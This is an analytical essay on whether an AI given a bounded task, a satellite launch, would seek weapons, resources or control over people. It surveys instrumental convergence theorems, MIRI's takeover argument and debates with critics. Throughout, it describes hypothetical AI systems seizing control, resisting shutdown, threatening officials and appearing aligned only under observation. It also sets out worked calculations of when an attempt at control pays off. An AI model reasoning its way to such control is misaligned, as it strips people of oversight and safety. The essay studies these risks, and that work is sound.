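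Making these estimates perfectly would use up the computation they are meant to save. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), choosing the best possible sequence of thoughts is an intractable problem, and a good reasoner may do better with no such planning than with perfect planning, because it reaches the same answer with less computation. A modest amount of planning can be better than either. A reasoner could simplify the problem by considering only whether its next thought is worth the time, but Hay and colleagues find that this tends to make it stop too early, since it often takes more than one thought to change a decision. An AI that spends a minute on nuclear war may learn only that the danger depends on the orbit, and would need another minute to look at the orbit it has chosen.

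Fast search doesn't answer Fodor's objection either. The encyclopedia notes that a search engine can instantly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but the puzzle is how a system would first work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its task.

The objection is a good one, but it matters less for nuclear war than for most threats. Engineers connected nuclear explosions with satellites in 1962 and have written about the connection ever since, so the AI only has to remember it. Fodor's problem is harder when nobody has yet connected a threat with satellites. Even then, the AI doesn't have to think of everything at the start. Dennett suggests that people avoid many disasters because they remember other people's mistakes and keep checking their progress, and an AI could do both.

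### What do language models bring up?

Programmers had to supply early planners with every fact, including, in one of Dennett's examples, that beer is no longer in the bottle once it is in the glass. Language models learn to predict text from an enormous amount of writing, so they have already learned a great deal about nuclear risk before anyone asks them to plan a satellite. Their training and the text so far make some continuations more likely than others, without the models having to go through a store of sentences and test each one for relevance.

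This resembles an older proposal by the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, who wanted to give programs a stock of typical situations and the features that usually matter in each. Dennett thought such programs did well in familiar situations but badly when the world departed from the pattern. Language models have far more patterns and can combine them, but they may still be more likely to mention war where documents usually do, such as in the part of a launch contract that excuses delays, than where the connection is unusual. The frame problem may also affect language models, since some philosophers argue that it arises for neural networks as well as for the old planners.

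The prompt matters as well. A request for a parts list gives a model little reason to bring up war, while a request for everything that could end the mission practically invites it. A model may also pick up the subject if the customer is an army. Developers then train models further, and depending on what they reward, a model may give a short answer that covers only the main risks or a long one that lists everything. (Whether training also favours thoughts outside the task is a separate question.)

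*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies Russell and Wefald's rule to these systems, so that a model should stop thinking and act when further computation wouldn't help enough to justify the time and computing power it takes. A real model may fall short of this standard by thinking too much or too little. It might write pages about nuclear war when working on a weather balloon, or never mention the subject when working on a military satellite.

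We know of no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures which risks models raise without prompting when they plan a project, though one may well exist. A simple test would be to give a model the same satellite order many times, without mentioning risks, and count how many of its plans bring up nuclear war. Researchers could then change the customer, or how long the model may think, and count again. They would also have to compare the satellite designs to see whether the plans that mention war differ in any other way from those that don't.

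## Would weapons or control help with a narrow goal?

Suppose the AI has thought of everything that could stop the satellite, from a nuclear war to an official who refuses a launch licence. Weapons, or control over the people who make such decisions, might then look useful. Several researchers have tried to prove that more resources, options or power help with almost any goal. Philosophers have since questioned how much these theorems show, and it is also unclear how far the theorems apply to one known goal, such as putting a particular satellite in orbit by a particular date. Even a proof that weapons or control would be useful to the AI wouldn't establish that it would pursue them.

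### Taking resources from a place the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a universe of separate regions. The agent scores each region by its final state and adds up the scores. At each step, it divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Resources can be energy, matter or technology, and having more of them makes more actions possible. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent knows the result of every action and picks the plan with the highest total score.

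An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same score, but it may still have a use for the region's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a way of getting them a "cheap lunch" if it produces new resources and eventually replaces any it used. Solar panels are an example, because they take energy to make but later generate more than that.

They prove two main results about such a region:

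- If the agent's best plan leaves enough resources idle to pay for a cheap lunch, the agent can add the cheap lunch without lowering its score. At least one of its best plans therefore takes resources from the region.
- If the new resources also allow a strictly higher score elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.

The proof of the stronger result is short. A plan that takes nothing from the region can at most achieve the best outcome elsewhere that is possible without the region's resources. A plan that takes those resources achieves a better outcome elsewhere, and the region's score is the same either way. So a plan that takes nothing can't be the best.

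Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of cells. Each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, where X means the cell is used up. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with enough 0s, every best plan burns all, or all but one, of the cells in the region it doesn't care about. They suggest thinking of that region as the one where people live.

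The paper uses the model to answer critics who expect a powerful AI to leave people alone because there is far more energy in space. The agent could take resources from both Earth and space, so the critics would have to show that stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields. Other critics expect the AI to trade with people instead of taking their resources by force. In the model, it trades only as long as trade gains it more than force would.

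### One satellite in the toy universe

Suppose instead that only one cell in the universe counts toward the goal, and call that cell the satellite. If it starts as a 0, the agent has to burn one other cell to get the energy to change it. After that, more energy can't raise the score, so the stronger result no longer applies to the remaining cells, though the weaker one still does. A plan that burns all the remaining cells scores exactly as well as one that spares them. Even a tiny penalty for each burnt cell would break the tie in favour of sparing them.

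In the toy universe, changing a 0 into a 1 always works, but a real launch can fail. Suppose each attempt uses one unit of energy and works nine times in ten, and the agent has to collect all its energy before the launch date. One unit gives it a 90 per cent chance of success, two give 99 per cent and three give 99.9 per cent. Every extra unit now helps a little, like the extra checks on the 32 paperclips. But if the agent values the satellite at 100 and each unit of energy at 1, the second unit adds 9 to the expected value and the third adds only 0.9, which is less than the energy is worth, so the agent stops at two.

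A goal that can be fully met therefore limits how useful extra resources can be, though uncertainty leaves them some use. This limit matters when the AI cares somewhat about the region that holds the resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also show that every best plan for such an agent still takes the region's resources if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could matter to the agent. Suppose success is worth 100 units and an ordinary plan gives the satellite a 95 per cent chance of success. The AI can then gain at most 5 units from anything else it does, so it would leave a neighbour's land alone if it counted the damage as a loss of 6. An AI that wants digits of pi has no such ceiling, so the same concern for the neighbour might not be enough to stop it.

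The agent also has to care about leaving the people's region as it is. In the toy universe, an agent that cares about the region only as another place to put 1s will rearrange or burn nearly all of it.

The model is weak evidence about weapons. It counts both building a solar panel in a desert and conquest as taking resources, and conquest is a "cheap lunch" only if it returns all the resources it uses, which the missiles in the earlier comparison did not. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also note that their model can include other agents only by assuming that the main agent can predict the results of its actions wherever those others are. No real system could find the best plan exactly, and they say the model can't be used to predict when a more limited system would start to behave like this.

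### Why do more options usually help?

Alexander Turner and colleagues published another well-known set of theorems in 2021. As Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes their setting, an agent moves forever among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best policy for most reward functions keeps more options open. (A reward function assigns a reward to each state, and a policy tells the agent what to do in each.)

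Suppose, for example, that an agent has to choose between two doors. The first leads to a single end state, A. The second lets it choose between two end states, B and C. If we draw the three rewards independently from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest one, so the best state is behind the second door two times in three. We get the same result if we take any three different rewards, such as 10, 5 and 0, and shuffle them among the states, because A gets the 10 in only two of the six possible assignments.

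The bias increases with the number of options. In a game that Gallow describes, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes and random desires, the first prize is the best only one time in ten, so the agent should usually wait. If one option is being switched off and the others are things the agent could do while it is on, the same reasoning favours staying on.

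For the satellite, a working satellite is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, so the rewards are no longer random. The agent should choose whichever door leads to the satellite, regardless of how many end states each door offers. If the AI can either book a guaranteed launch in March or keep its choice of forty dates that all fall after the deadline, it should book March. Extra dates before the deadline would be useful only if the March launch were uncertain.

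Turner's agent also never stops collecting rewards, whereas an AI that only has to get a satellite into orbit by a certain date is rewarded once. After that, every future is worth the same to the AI, including one in which someone switches it off.

### How strong is the bias?

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that we should treat an AI's desires as random, and asks which choices they would favour. He assumes that its desires about different possible worlds are independent and that we have no reason to expect it to like one world more than another. In any one-off choice between two acts, such as buying missiles or not buying them, the AI is then equally likely to prefer either.

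When there are three or more acts, the AI's choice is biased towards those that leave less to chance. An act with a certain result leads to one world, which the AI might like very much. The value of an act with many possible results tends to average out, because the AI likes some of the possible worlds and dislikes others. The bias can be mild. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the AI chooses the three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

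Gallow finds two more biases when an AI makes a series of choices, one towards having more choices later and one towards keeping its current desires. The reasoning about desires resembles the example with the doors. If the AI changes its desires, its later self will pick a particular outcome, but if it keeps them, it can choose the better of two.

An option that gives an agent more choices can also put its survival at risk. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires will often play, because far more of its possible plans begin that way. Gallow concludes that most of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list don't follow from rationality and random desires alone.

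Tarsney partly defends the thesis. He points out that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent AI will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He also treats survival differently, because it adds possibilities without removing any. A dead agent can't affect anything, but a living one could usually get the same result by doing nothing.

This conflicts with Gallow's result because Gallow allows the AI to care about how an outcome comes about. Doing nothing and being dead are then different outcomes, even if the rest of the world is the same. Tarsney's assumption fits better for an AI whose goal concerns only the satellite, because that AI doesn't care how it achieves the goal. If the AI also cared about obeying the law, a legal launch and an illegal one would be different outcomes, as Gallow allows.

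### Can we rank options by power?

Tarsney understands power as the ability to influence how likely different outcomes are. In the simplest version, one position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent do everything the other does, and more. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to prefer the more powerful position. But for the AI's satellite task, only the highest achievable chance of success matters. If control over a parliament gave the AI many new abilities, but none made the satellite more likely to work, that control would be worth nothing to it.

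Some positions make an agent better able to achieve any goal. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others gains from such a position, including the satellite AI. The proof doesn't assume random goals, so knowing an AI's goal isn't enough reason to dismiss all the theorems. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power are close to being useful for every goal, but he admits that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs. Weapons are less broadly useful, since money spent on missiles can't buy solar cells, and the launch site's operators may refuse to work with an AI that owns missiles.

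Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof works for three or more outcomes and is easiest to follow with four. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 50 per cent, which leaves the rest at about 17 per cent each. The table shows the highest chance of a good outcome in each position for an agent that likes only one outcome and an agent that likes three.

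| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes one outcome of four | 33% | 50% |
| Likes three outcomes of four | 100% | 83% |

Which position is more powerful depends on the agent. An AI that still has to build the satellite may resemble the agent that is hard to please, because it can fail in many ways and needs the power to make one particular thing happen. Once the satellite is working, the AI may benefit more from a veto over the few events that could destroy the satellite. The kind of power that helps could therefore change during a single project.

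The main exception is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for any goal. Nearly absolute power is almost as good, so the thesis of instrumental convergence predicts more about an AI with a real chance of getting it. Tarsney adds that such power may not tempt an AI if its prospects are already very good or if the drawbacks are very large.

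Both exceptions matter for the satellite. If an ordinary plan has a 95 per cent chance of success, absolute power would raise it to 100 per cent. Even if seeking power used no resources, it would be worthwhile only if the attempt had less than a 5 per cent chance of ruining the project. By contrast, an AI that wants digits of pi could calculate a million times as many with absolute power. If it simply maximises the expected number of digits, it should try for power even if the attempt has a 99.99 per cent chance of failing and leaving it with no digits.

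Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of little use for predicting what AI systems will do in a world with many powerful competitors, where nobody can get close to absolute power. He also notes that power doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. If a group of friends will agree to whatever pizza toppings any one of them suggests, each friend has absolute power over the pizza. Similarly, an AI that gets a launch date by asking for it has all the power over the date that it needs.

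### What would weapons help with, compared to what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. In his example, a job applicant will get the job by writing to the head of department or the dean, but not by writing to the president of the college. Writing to the dean promotes the applicant's goal compared with writing to the president, but not compared with writing to the head of department.

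Saying that an action would promote a goal, without saying what the action is compared with, can make an argument sound more alarming than it is. Sharadin jokes that cooking and eating people would promote almost any goal a man called Brett might have, compared with cooking and eating poison. This is a reason to fear Brett only if he is likely to have to choose between the two.

In the earlier satellite calculations, how much weapons help depends on what they are compared with. In the 8-year case that favoured weapons most, they gained 0.69 units compared with doing nothing, but only 0.09 compared with a spare satellite. Comparing weapons with the best harmless alternative is more useful, because the AI is free to choose that alternative.

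Sharadin argues that extreme resources don't promote every goal better than moderate ones do. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. This may be wrong even for gum, since the shop might be closing and a million dollars could persuade the owner to stay open for another minute. Sharadin ignores the strength of reasons in his main argument, but he suspects that any such reasons to acquire extreme resources are usually very weak. For bounded tasks, that seems easier to defend than the claim that no such reasons exist.

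A satellite project falls between the gum and the digits of pi in how much extra resources help. The first $200 million may be essential and the next $50 million may pay for useful tests, but it is hard to see how another $10 billion would help. Sharadin calls goals like calculating pi "open-ended" and accepts that more resources can keep helping with them, but he argues that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended.

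Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. On that view, a large bank balance doesn't promote launching a satellite, since it doesn't make the world more like one with the satellite in orbit. But a signed launch contract arguably doesn't either, so this view seems too strict for a project that is largely preparation. Sharadin notes that its supporters usually combine it with the view that raising the probability of success also promotes a goal.

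### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that many of these theorems don't support the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity, because they prove something else. Turner and colleagues' results, for example, concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an AI can keep its options open by reserving a second launch date. Even a proof that AI systems will want some power wouldn't show that they will want enough to disempower everyone, just as Thorstad likes to be paid every month but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

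Thorstad also finds the imaginary agents implausible, because they are clever enough to defeat humanity yet too simple to understand or respond to reasons against doing so. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could reply that an agent can understand what people want and still be indifferent to it. Thorstad accepts that understanding isn't the same as motivation, but he says that anyone who expects AI to lack moral motivation has to argue for that claim.

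His objection about designers matters most for the satellite. Theorems about random goals describe what might happen if designers used no judgement, but real designers choose what to train a system for. Training may still give the AI a different goal from the one they intended, and random goals could represent our ignorance of that goal. This is a fair reason to worry about an AI whose goals we don't know, but in this example we know the AI's goal is the satellite. And even an unintended goal is unlikely to be a random draw from all possible goals.

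The two sides are closer than they first appear. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that designers should either avoid building maximisers or give them goals that properly take people into account. They don't claim that every powerful AI is dangerous. The remaining disagreement is largely about how hard it will be to follow this advice, which the theorems can't resolve. Tarsney, who defends part of the thesis, says it is unclear whether it will be hard.

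### When control helps with a bounded task

In a satellite project, control over other people is useful mainly because it prevents them from stopping it. Suppose the satellite is worth 100 units and has a 95 per cent chance of working if nobody interferes. Let h be the chance that other people, such as officials, competitors or a government at war, stop the project if the AI leaves them alone. Let r be the chance that the AI's attempt to take control fails and ends the project, and let C be the value lost by trying. If the attempt succeeds, nobody can stop the project.

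Without control, the project is worth 95 × (1 − h) on average. With an attempt at control, it is worth 95 × (1 − r) − C. The difference is the net gain from trying:

95 × (h − r) − C

The table gives this gain for several invented cases.

| Chance that others stop the project | Risk that the attempt fails | Cost of the attempt | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 10 | −27.1 |
| 2% | 0.01% | 10 | −8.1 |
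| 2% | 0.01% | 1 | +0.9 |
| 60% | 20% | 50 | −12.0 |
| 60% | 20% | 10 | +28.0 |
| 60% | 70% | 10 | −19.5 |

Control helps when others are likely to stop the project, taking control requires few resources and the attempt is unlikely to fail. If others probably won't interfere, the attempt has to require very few resources and carry very little risk. The AI can accept a considerable risk when interference is likely, but the attempt must still be less likely to end the project than the people it is meant to control are.

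Control also has to be better than ordinary ways of dealing with those people. Suppose a ministry has a 60 per cent chance of cancelling the launch because it worries about debris. For 1 unit, the AI could change the design and explain the change to the ministry, lowering the chance to 15 per cent. This gains about 41.8 units, compared with 28 for the better attempt at control in the table. Once the ministry is satisfied, an attempt at control with a 20 per cent risk of failure would do more harm than good, even if the attempt used no resources.

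An AI close to absolute power could take control with little effort and almost no risk. It could therefore gain from control even if others had only a 2 per cent chance of stopping the project, although the gain could never exceed 1.9 units.

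## Does "it would help" mean "the AI would do it"?

Even if control over a government would make the satellite slightly more likely to work, the AI might not seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's statement of the thesis. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as money or power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Bostrom treats Goal Pursuit as a consequence of Goal Realization, and many later writers do the same.

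Thorstad objects that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. He wouldn't rob a bank, for example, because he values fairness, the law and other people's welfare as well as money. Goal Pursuit also covers an AI that only asks its owners for a larger budget, so the claim could be true without the catastrophe people fear.

The alarming argument about the satellite therefore needs a premise that people often leave out:

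1. Control would make the satellite more likely to work.
2. Nothing else that guides the AI's choices outweighs this benefit.
3. Therefore the AI would seek control.

The second premise is the missing one. It is true by definition for a maximiser whose score counts only the satellite, but for any other AI it needs an argument.

Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned, meaning that they will have some goals people wouldn't want them to have. But an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, and it would be no threat to anyone. He describes two much worse kinds. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", it values some achievable goal so highly that the goal outweighs that harm.

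With a single satellite, the gain from taking control is unlikely to swamp the harm, because control could add at most the 5 units out of 100 that an ordinary plan leaves to chance. The greater worry is that the AI would give the harm too little weight. If it counted the harm as a tenth of a unit, it would have little reason to hold back.

Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell to show that modern systems are less crude than this. In the story, a superintelligent AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone on Earth tumours to test its drugs on. GPT-4o rejected the idea and said that the point of curing cancer was to save lives. This is some evidence that a language model wouldn't misunderstand such an order, but poor evidence of how a far more capable system would act, since describing the right choice is easier than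 making it.

### Why MIRI expects a capable AI to seek control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, thinks the missing premise follows from the ability to finish long projects. MIRI's *The Problem* describes solving problems over a long period as "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". MIRI uses "goal-oriented" to mean only that an AI persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a particular outcome, which doesn't require feelings or human desires.

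MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that always plays to win, plans for future obstacles and changes its plans at once when an opponent blocks them. People who think that ChatGPT has no real goals also tend to say that it is bad at large engineering projects, and MIRI suspects that the two observations are connected. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Large projects in the real world keep meeting obstacles that nobody listed in advance.
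2. An AI that reliably finishes such projects must be good at getting round obstacles and must be disposed to keep going.
3. For such an AI, people who might interfere with it, switch it off or change its goal are obstacles like any others.
4. Gaining power and resources is often the best way to deal with obstacles.
5. Therefore a sufficiently capable AI will tend to seek power, unless its goals give it a reason not to.

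Critics mainly dispute the third step. A project manager can be very good at handling strikes, late deliveries and bad weather and still accept a minister's refusal as final. MIRI replies that the dangerous behaviour and the useful behaviour come from the same mechanisms, and that what looks like power-seeking in one setting would count as "good hustle" in another. An AI that phones forty suppliers in one night to replace a cracked valve might be just as persistent with an official who withholds a licence. This is a good reason to expect persistence, but it doesn't establish that persistence has no limits, since the project manager is also persistent and still accepts the minister's refusal.

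The "unless" in the conclusion matters because MIRI doesn't expect developers to succeed in giving an AI the goal they intend. Training adjusts a system until it behaves well, but many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but left them with a taste for sugar and fat that now leads them to junk food. MIRI thinks developers are so far from being able to choose a superintelligence's goal that they couldn't even cause a disaster in which it carries out a careless wish.

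If that is right, the company's order never becomes the AI's final goal. The AI might build the satellite because doing so suits it for now, while its final goal is something quite different and possibly endless. We could then infer little from the order's budget and delivery date about how much power the AI could use. This is a more serious challenge to the reassuring view than the threat of war, but it also changes the example, because a nuclear war would matter to such an AI because of its own plans, whether or not it threatened the satellite.

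The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has an example similar to the satellite one. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to pursue its goals without worrying about how a pandemic or a nuclear explosion might affect its power supply, so it builds its own infrastructure and makes sure that people can't explode nuclear weapons anywhere near it. It also prefers plans in which nobody else makes important decisions, and fast plans, because less can go wrong in a week than in a century.

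That superintelligence does everything in the four claims, from noticing the threat to taking control of the people who pose it. But it also has some preferences that can never be fully satisfied, and it can outwit all of humanity. A company's satellite AI might have neither feature. Its preference for reliable plans would still give it a small reason to seek control, but whether it would do so depends on what else it takes into account. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a superintelligence could care deeply about people, though they don't expect current methods to produce one that does.

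### Red cars and blue cars

The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned Yudkowsky about the link between intelligence and power-seeking in September 2021. In the transcript, Ngo and Yudkowsky discuss whether an AI could become much better than people at mathematics or science without also becoming inclined to take over the world. (Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one of his replies as his main argument, because he was answering Ngo's particular doubts.)

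Yudkowsky replied that very different tasks draw on the same ability to search for actions that lead to a high-scoring result. People didn't evolve a special part of the brain for designing cars, and they prove theorems with brains that evolved while their ancestors were chipping stone axes. Likewise, an AI trained to drive red cars could easily drive blue ones. If training for a difficult task produces this general ability, and the same ability can be used to gain power, then an AI that is good enough at the task is already close to one that could take over.

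Ngo mostly disputed how much of that general ability the training would produce. He argued that people seek power partly because evolution rewarded their ancestors for it, but that evolution did very little to make people good at science. It should therefore be easier to build an AI with Einstein's level of ability in science than one with that level of ability in taking over the world. An AI trained only to answer questions might never acquire long-term memory or much self-awareness, because neither would improve its answers.

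Yudkowsky agreed that an AI might prove theorems far better than any person without having goals in the real world. He thought science was more dangerous, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the world and plan experiments to test them. Ngo replied that a system could have a little of this ability without having a lot.

The satellite AI is a difficult case for Ngo because running a satellite project requires long-term memory, motivation and consistent effort over long periods. Ngo said the work of a chief executive requires the same three things, and he contrasted that work with mathematics. He also pointed to GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that could reason a little but soon lost track of what it was doing. Later models are better at keeping to a task, and MIRI cites OpenAI's o1 as a model that plans further ahead and is also more tenacious.

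The comparison with cars supports claims about what an AI could do more than claims about what it would do. Yudkowsky said that an AI that has learned to drive red cars may never drive a blue one. He worried that it would be able to if anything ever pointed it towards blue cars. Similarly, skill at negotiating launch contracts might make an AI good at manipulating ministers, but that doesn't mean it would manipulate them.

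Ngo also suggested that developers could train an AI on many examples that reward obedience. He expected obedience to constrain the AI about as strongly as the survival instinct constrains people, who sometimes act against it. Yudkowsky answered that training hard on a goal tends to produce an AI that only went along with the goal during training. He also thought that following rules would be a clumsy way to act in a complicated world, since a rulebook covering every situation would be impossibly long. But Ngo wasn't proposing a rulebook, and an AI that tries to do what its operators want can still work out for itself how to replace a cracked valve.

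### Are most plans that work dangerous?

The danger may not depend on the AI's motives. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post by the blogger Raemon, reconstructs a conversation with the AI researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines someone asking an AI that only answers questions for a plan to cure cancer. He argues that most possible plans wouldn't work, that most that would work involve gaining resources and power, and that most ways of gaining power are bad for people. He concludes that the AI will probably return a dangerous plan, even if it is honest and has no ambitions of its own.

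A cautious researcher could read each plan and reject the dangerous ones. Raemon replies that the researcher might not be able to tell which plans are dangerous, and would have to read a huge number before finding a good one.

Wentworth's conclusion depends on an AI being more likely to propose a type of plan when there are more possible plans of that type. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 plans would put a satellite in orbit, and 990 of them involve seizing power. An AI that picked one at random would pick an ordinary plan only 1 per cent of the time. But suppose the AI learned to plan from engineering documents, and each ordinary plan is 1,000 times as likely to occur to it as each dangerous one. It would then pick an ordinary plan about 91 per cent of the time. How the AI searches matters at least as much as how many plans of each type there are, although an AI that proposes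 a dangerous plan one time in eleven would still need someone to check its work.

In a comment on the post, Ngo asked what would happen if one replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks: beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company, and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form for every task, but it is plainly wrong about chess, since chess programs win without seizing anything. Ngo was willing to accept the argument for the galaxy, and asked what made curing cancer more like taking over the galaxy than like playing chess.

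One commenter answered that a task becomes dangerous when it is both difficult and entangled with the real world. Ngo thought this made sense, but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times it. Nobody in the discussion could say where the threshold was.

Building a satellite is difficult and entangled with the real world, but companies have done it many times without taking over a country, so an AI has plenty of successful ordinary plans to learn from. Nobody has yet cured all cancers, so an AI with that task would have to search much further from anything people have tried. Wentworth's argument is therefore stronger for curing cancer than for building a communications satellite.

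### The AI that builds stadiums

In 2025, a critic of *The Problem* objected to MIRI's argument with this example. You are about to meet a stranger and wonder how many children they have. The answer is a whole number that fits into 32 bits of computer memory, so it lies between 0 and about 2.1 billion. More than 99.9 per cent of those numbers are larger than a million, so you conclude that the stranger probably has over a million children.

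The mistake is to replace a specific fact, X, with a vaguer one that follows from it, Y. The reasoner should estimate P(A | X), the probability of outcome A given X, but estimates P(A | Y) instead. The critic calls this "diagnostic dilution". The mistake does no harm when the lost detail doesn't affect the outcome. For example, a doctor can prescribe medicines, so a doctor can probably prescribe a weight-loss drug. The same reasoning would give the wrong answer for a vet, who can also prescribe medicines.

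The critic applies this to an AI that builds football stadiums. It has to plan, negotiate and recover from setbacks, so it is goal-directed in MIRI's sense. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, goal-directed agents in general tend to eliminate threats to themselves. But to conclude that the stadium builder would do so, we have to ignore its specific task. Nothing in that work, such as managing contractors, getting permits or arranging concrete deliveries, requires the AI to eliminate anyone.

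Several people replied to the critic. One used probability to ask how unusual a stadium builder would have to be. The goal-directed agents that don't eliminate threats include all the stadium builders that don't, so

P(not A | Y) ≥ P(X | Y) × P(not A | X)

Suppose 99 per cent of goal-directed agents eliminate threats, but only 10 per cent of those that complete long projects do. Then agents that complete long projects make up at most 0.01 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1 per cent, of all goal-directed agents. The commenter found this implausible, because one expects goal-directed agents to complete long projects.

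The critic answered that any particular project is a tiny part of the space of possible goals, so the condition is easy to meet. Even if most agents that eliminate threats can complete long projects, it doesn't follow that most agents that complete long projects eliminate threats. The sum can't settle this disagreement, because nobody knows how to count possible agents. Another commenter made a similar complaint about the children, pointing out that the absurd answer depends on treating every number up to 2.1 billion as equally likely.

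Other replies changed the project. An AI building a real stadium may face squatters, dishonest contractors and hostile regulators, so it needs a way to deal with threats. If training left it indifferent to the law, it might threaten the mayor to get a permit. If its job was to maximize the stadium's income indefinitely, it might do best by taking over the world economy and forcing everyone to buy tickets.

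The critic accepts that an AI under attack would need to defend itself, but an AI that resists hackers doesn't have to resist its owners. Pursuing income endlessly is a different task from building one stadium. It is more like calculating pi, which also never ends. The reply about the law depends on a fault in training, and someone would have to show that such a fault was likely.

The critic's point about logic seems right, and it applies equally to the satellite. An argument about goal-directed agents in general isn't enough when we know something more specific about the AI. But which specific facts we know also matters. If we know that an AI builds satellites, we know what it produces but much less about how it chooses between plans. It could be a maximiser, an AI that copies good engineering practice, or a large group of simple programs that each do one small job.

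MIRI could repair its argument by adding the premise that an AI that learns to pursue one goal well picks up the habits of goal-directed agents in general. Yudkowsky's comparison with cars supports a version of this premise, at least for abilities. The critic doubts that it holds for motives and thinks anyone who relies on it should state it openly and test it.

### Does training remove thoughts outside the task?

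Training might instead discourage an AI from thinking about anything except its task, because it strengthens whatever raises the score and weakens whatever wastes effort. Thinking about the opponent's family or the electricity supply never raises the score in chess, so a program that learns by playing chess shouldn't learn to think about them. Ngo made a related argument in a summary of his views, starting from the observation that AI systems mastered chess and other famous challenges with far less general ability than people had expected.

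This argument works only if the task is closed, meaning nothing outside it affects the score. Chess is closed for a program that can only output legal moves, but it quickly stops being closed if the program can do more. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* imagined an AI that gives a chess player advice in words. The AI tells the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that the player knows about his affair and loses on purpose.

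A satellite project is exposed to outside events, since exporters, insurers, the weather and foreign governments all affect whether the satellite reaches orbit. If developers trained an AI on many such projects, they would reward it for thinking about these things, and occasionally for thinking about war. The argument from training therefore gives little reason to expect the AI to overlook an outside threat.

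Training on a narrow task may still give some reason to expect that the AI wouldn't seek weapons. If buying missiles never helps in training, and developers penalise any attempt to buy them, training will discourage it. The AI might also learn to act as good engineers do, without asking how each action affects the probability of success. Such an AI could accept the argument that taking over the world would help, and still keep working on the solar panels instead of acting on it.

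In training, an AI could learn to reject weapons, or it could learn only that attempts to get them fail. Either lesson would produce the same behaviour until the AI found an attempt that would succeed. MIRI compares the usual tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse real power. This is a strong objection for a superintelligence that could take over. A satellite AI with modest powers would have fewer chances to succeed, and developers could learn from its failures without first risking everything.

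### Does the argument need an AI with a single goal?

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei says he thinks people who argue that power-seeking is inevitable mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. They assume that an AI single-mindedly pursues one coherent, narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found their models to be psychologically much more complex. Amodei also doubts that anyone can predict by reasoning alone how an AI will behave after training in millions of different situations. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

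Amodei's objection resembles Thorstad's. An incentive leads to an action only if it outweighs the agent's other motives. Current AI models seem to have many motives, so they won't necessarily seek power just because it would be useful. Amodei's company sells these models, so he can observe their behavior closely but also has a financial interest in the answer.

Critics dispute whether having many motives would make an AI safe. The superintelligence in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement may care about as many as ten million things, so their argument doesn't require an AI with a single goal. Suppose the satellite AI also wants to keep tidy accounts and, very slightly, to compute more digits of pi. Once the satellite works and the accounts balance, extra resources are useful only for computing more digits. The AI would then behave much as if pi had been its only goal.

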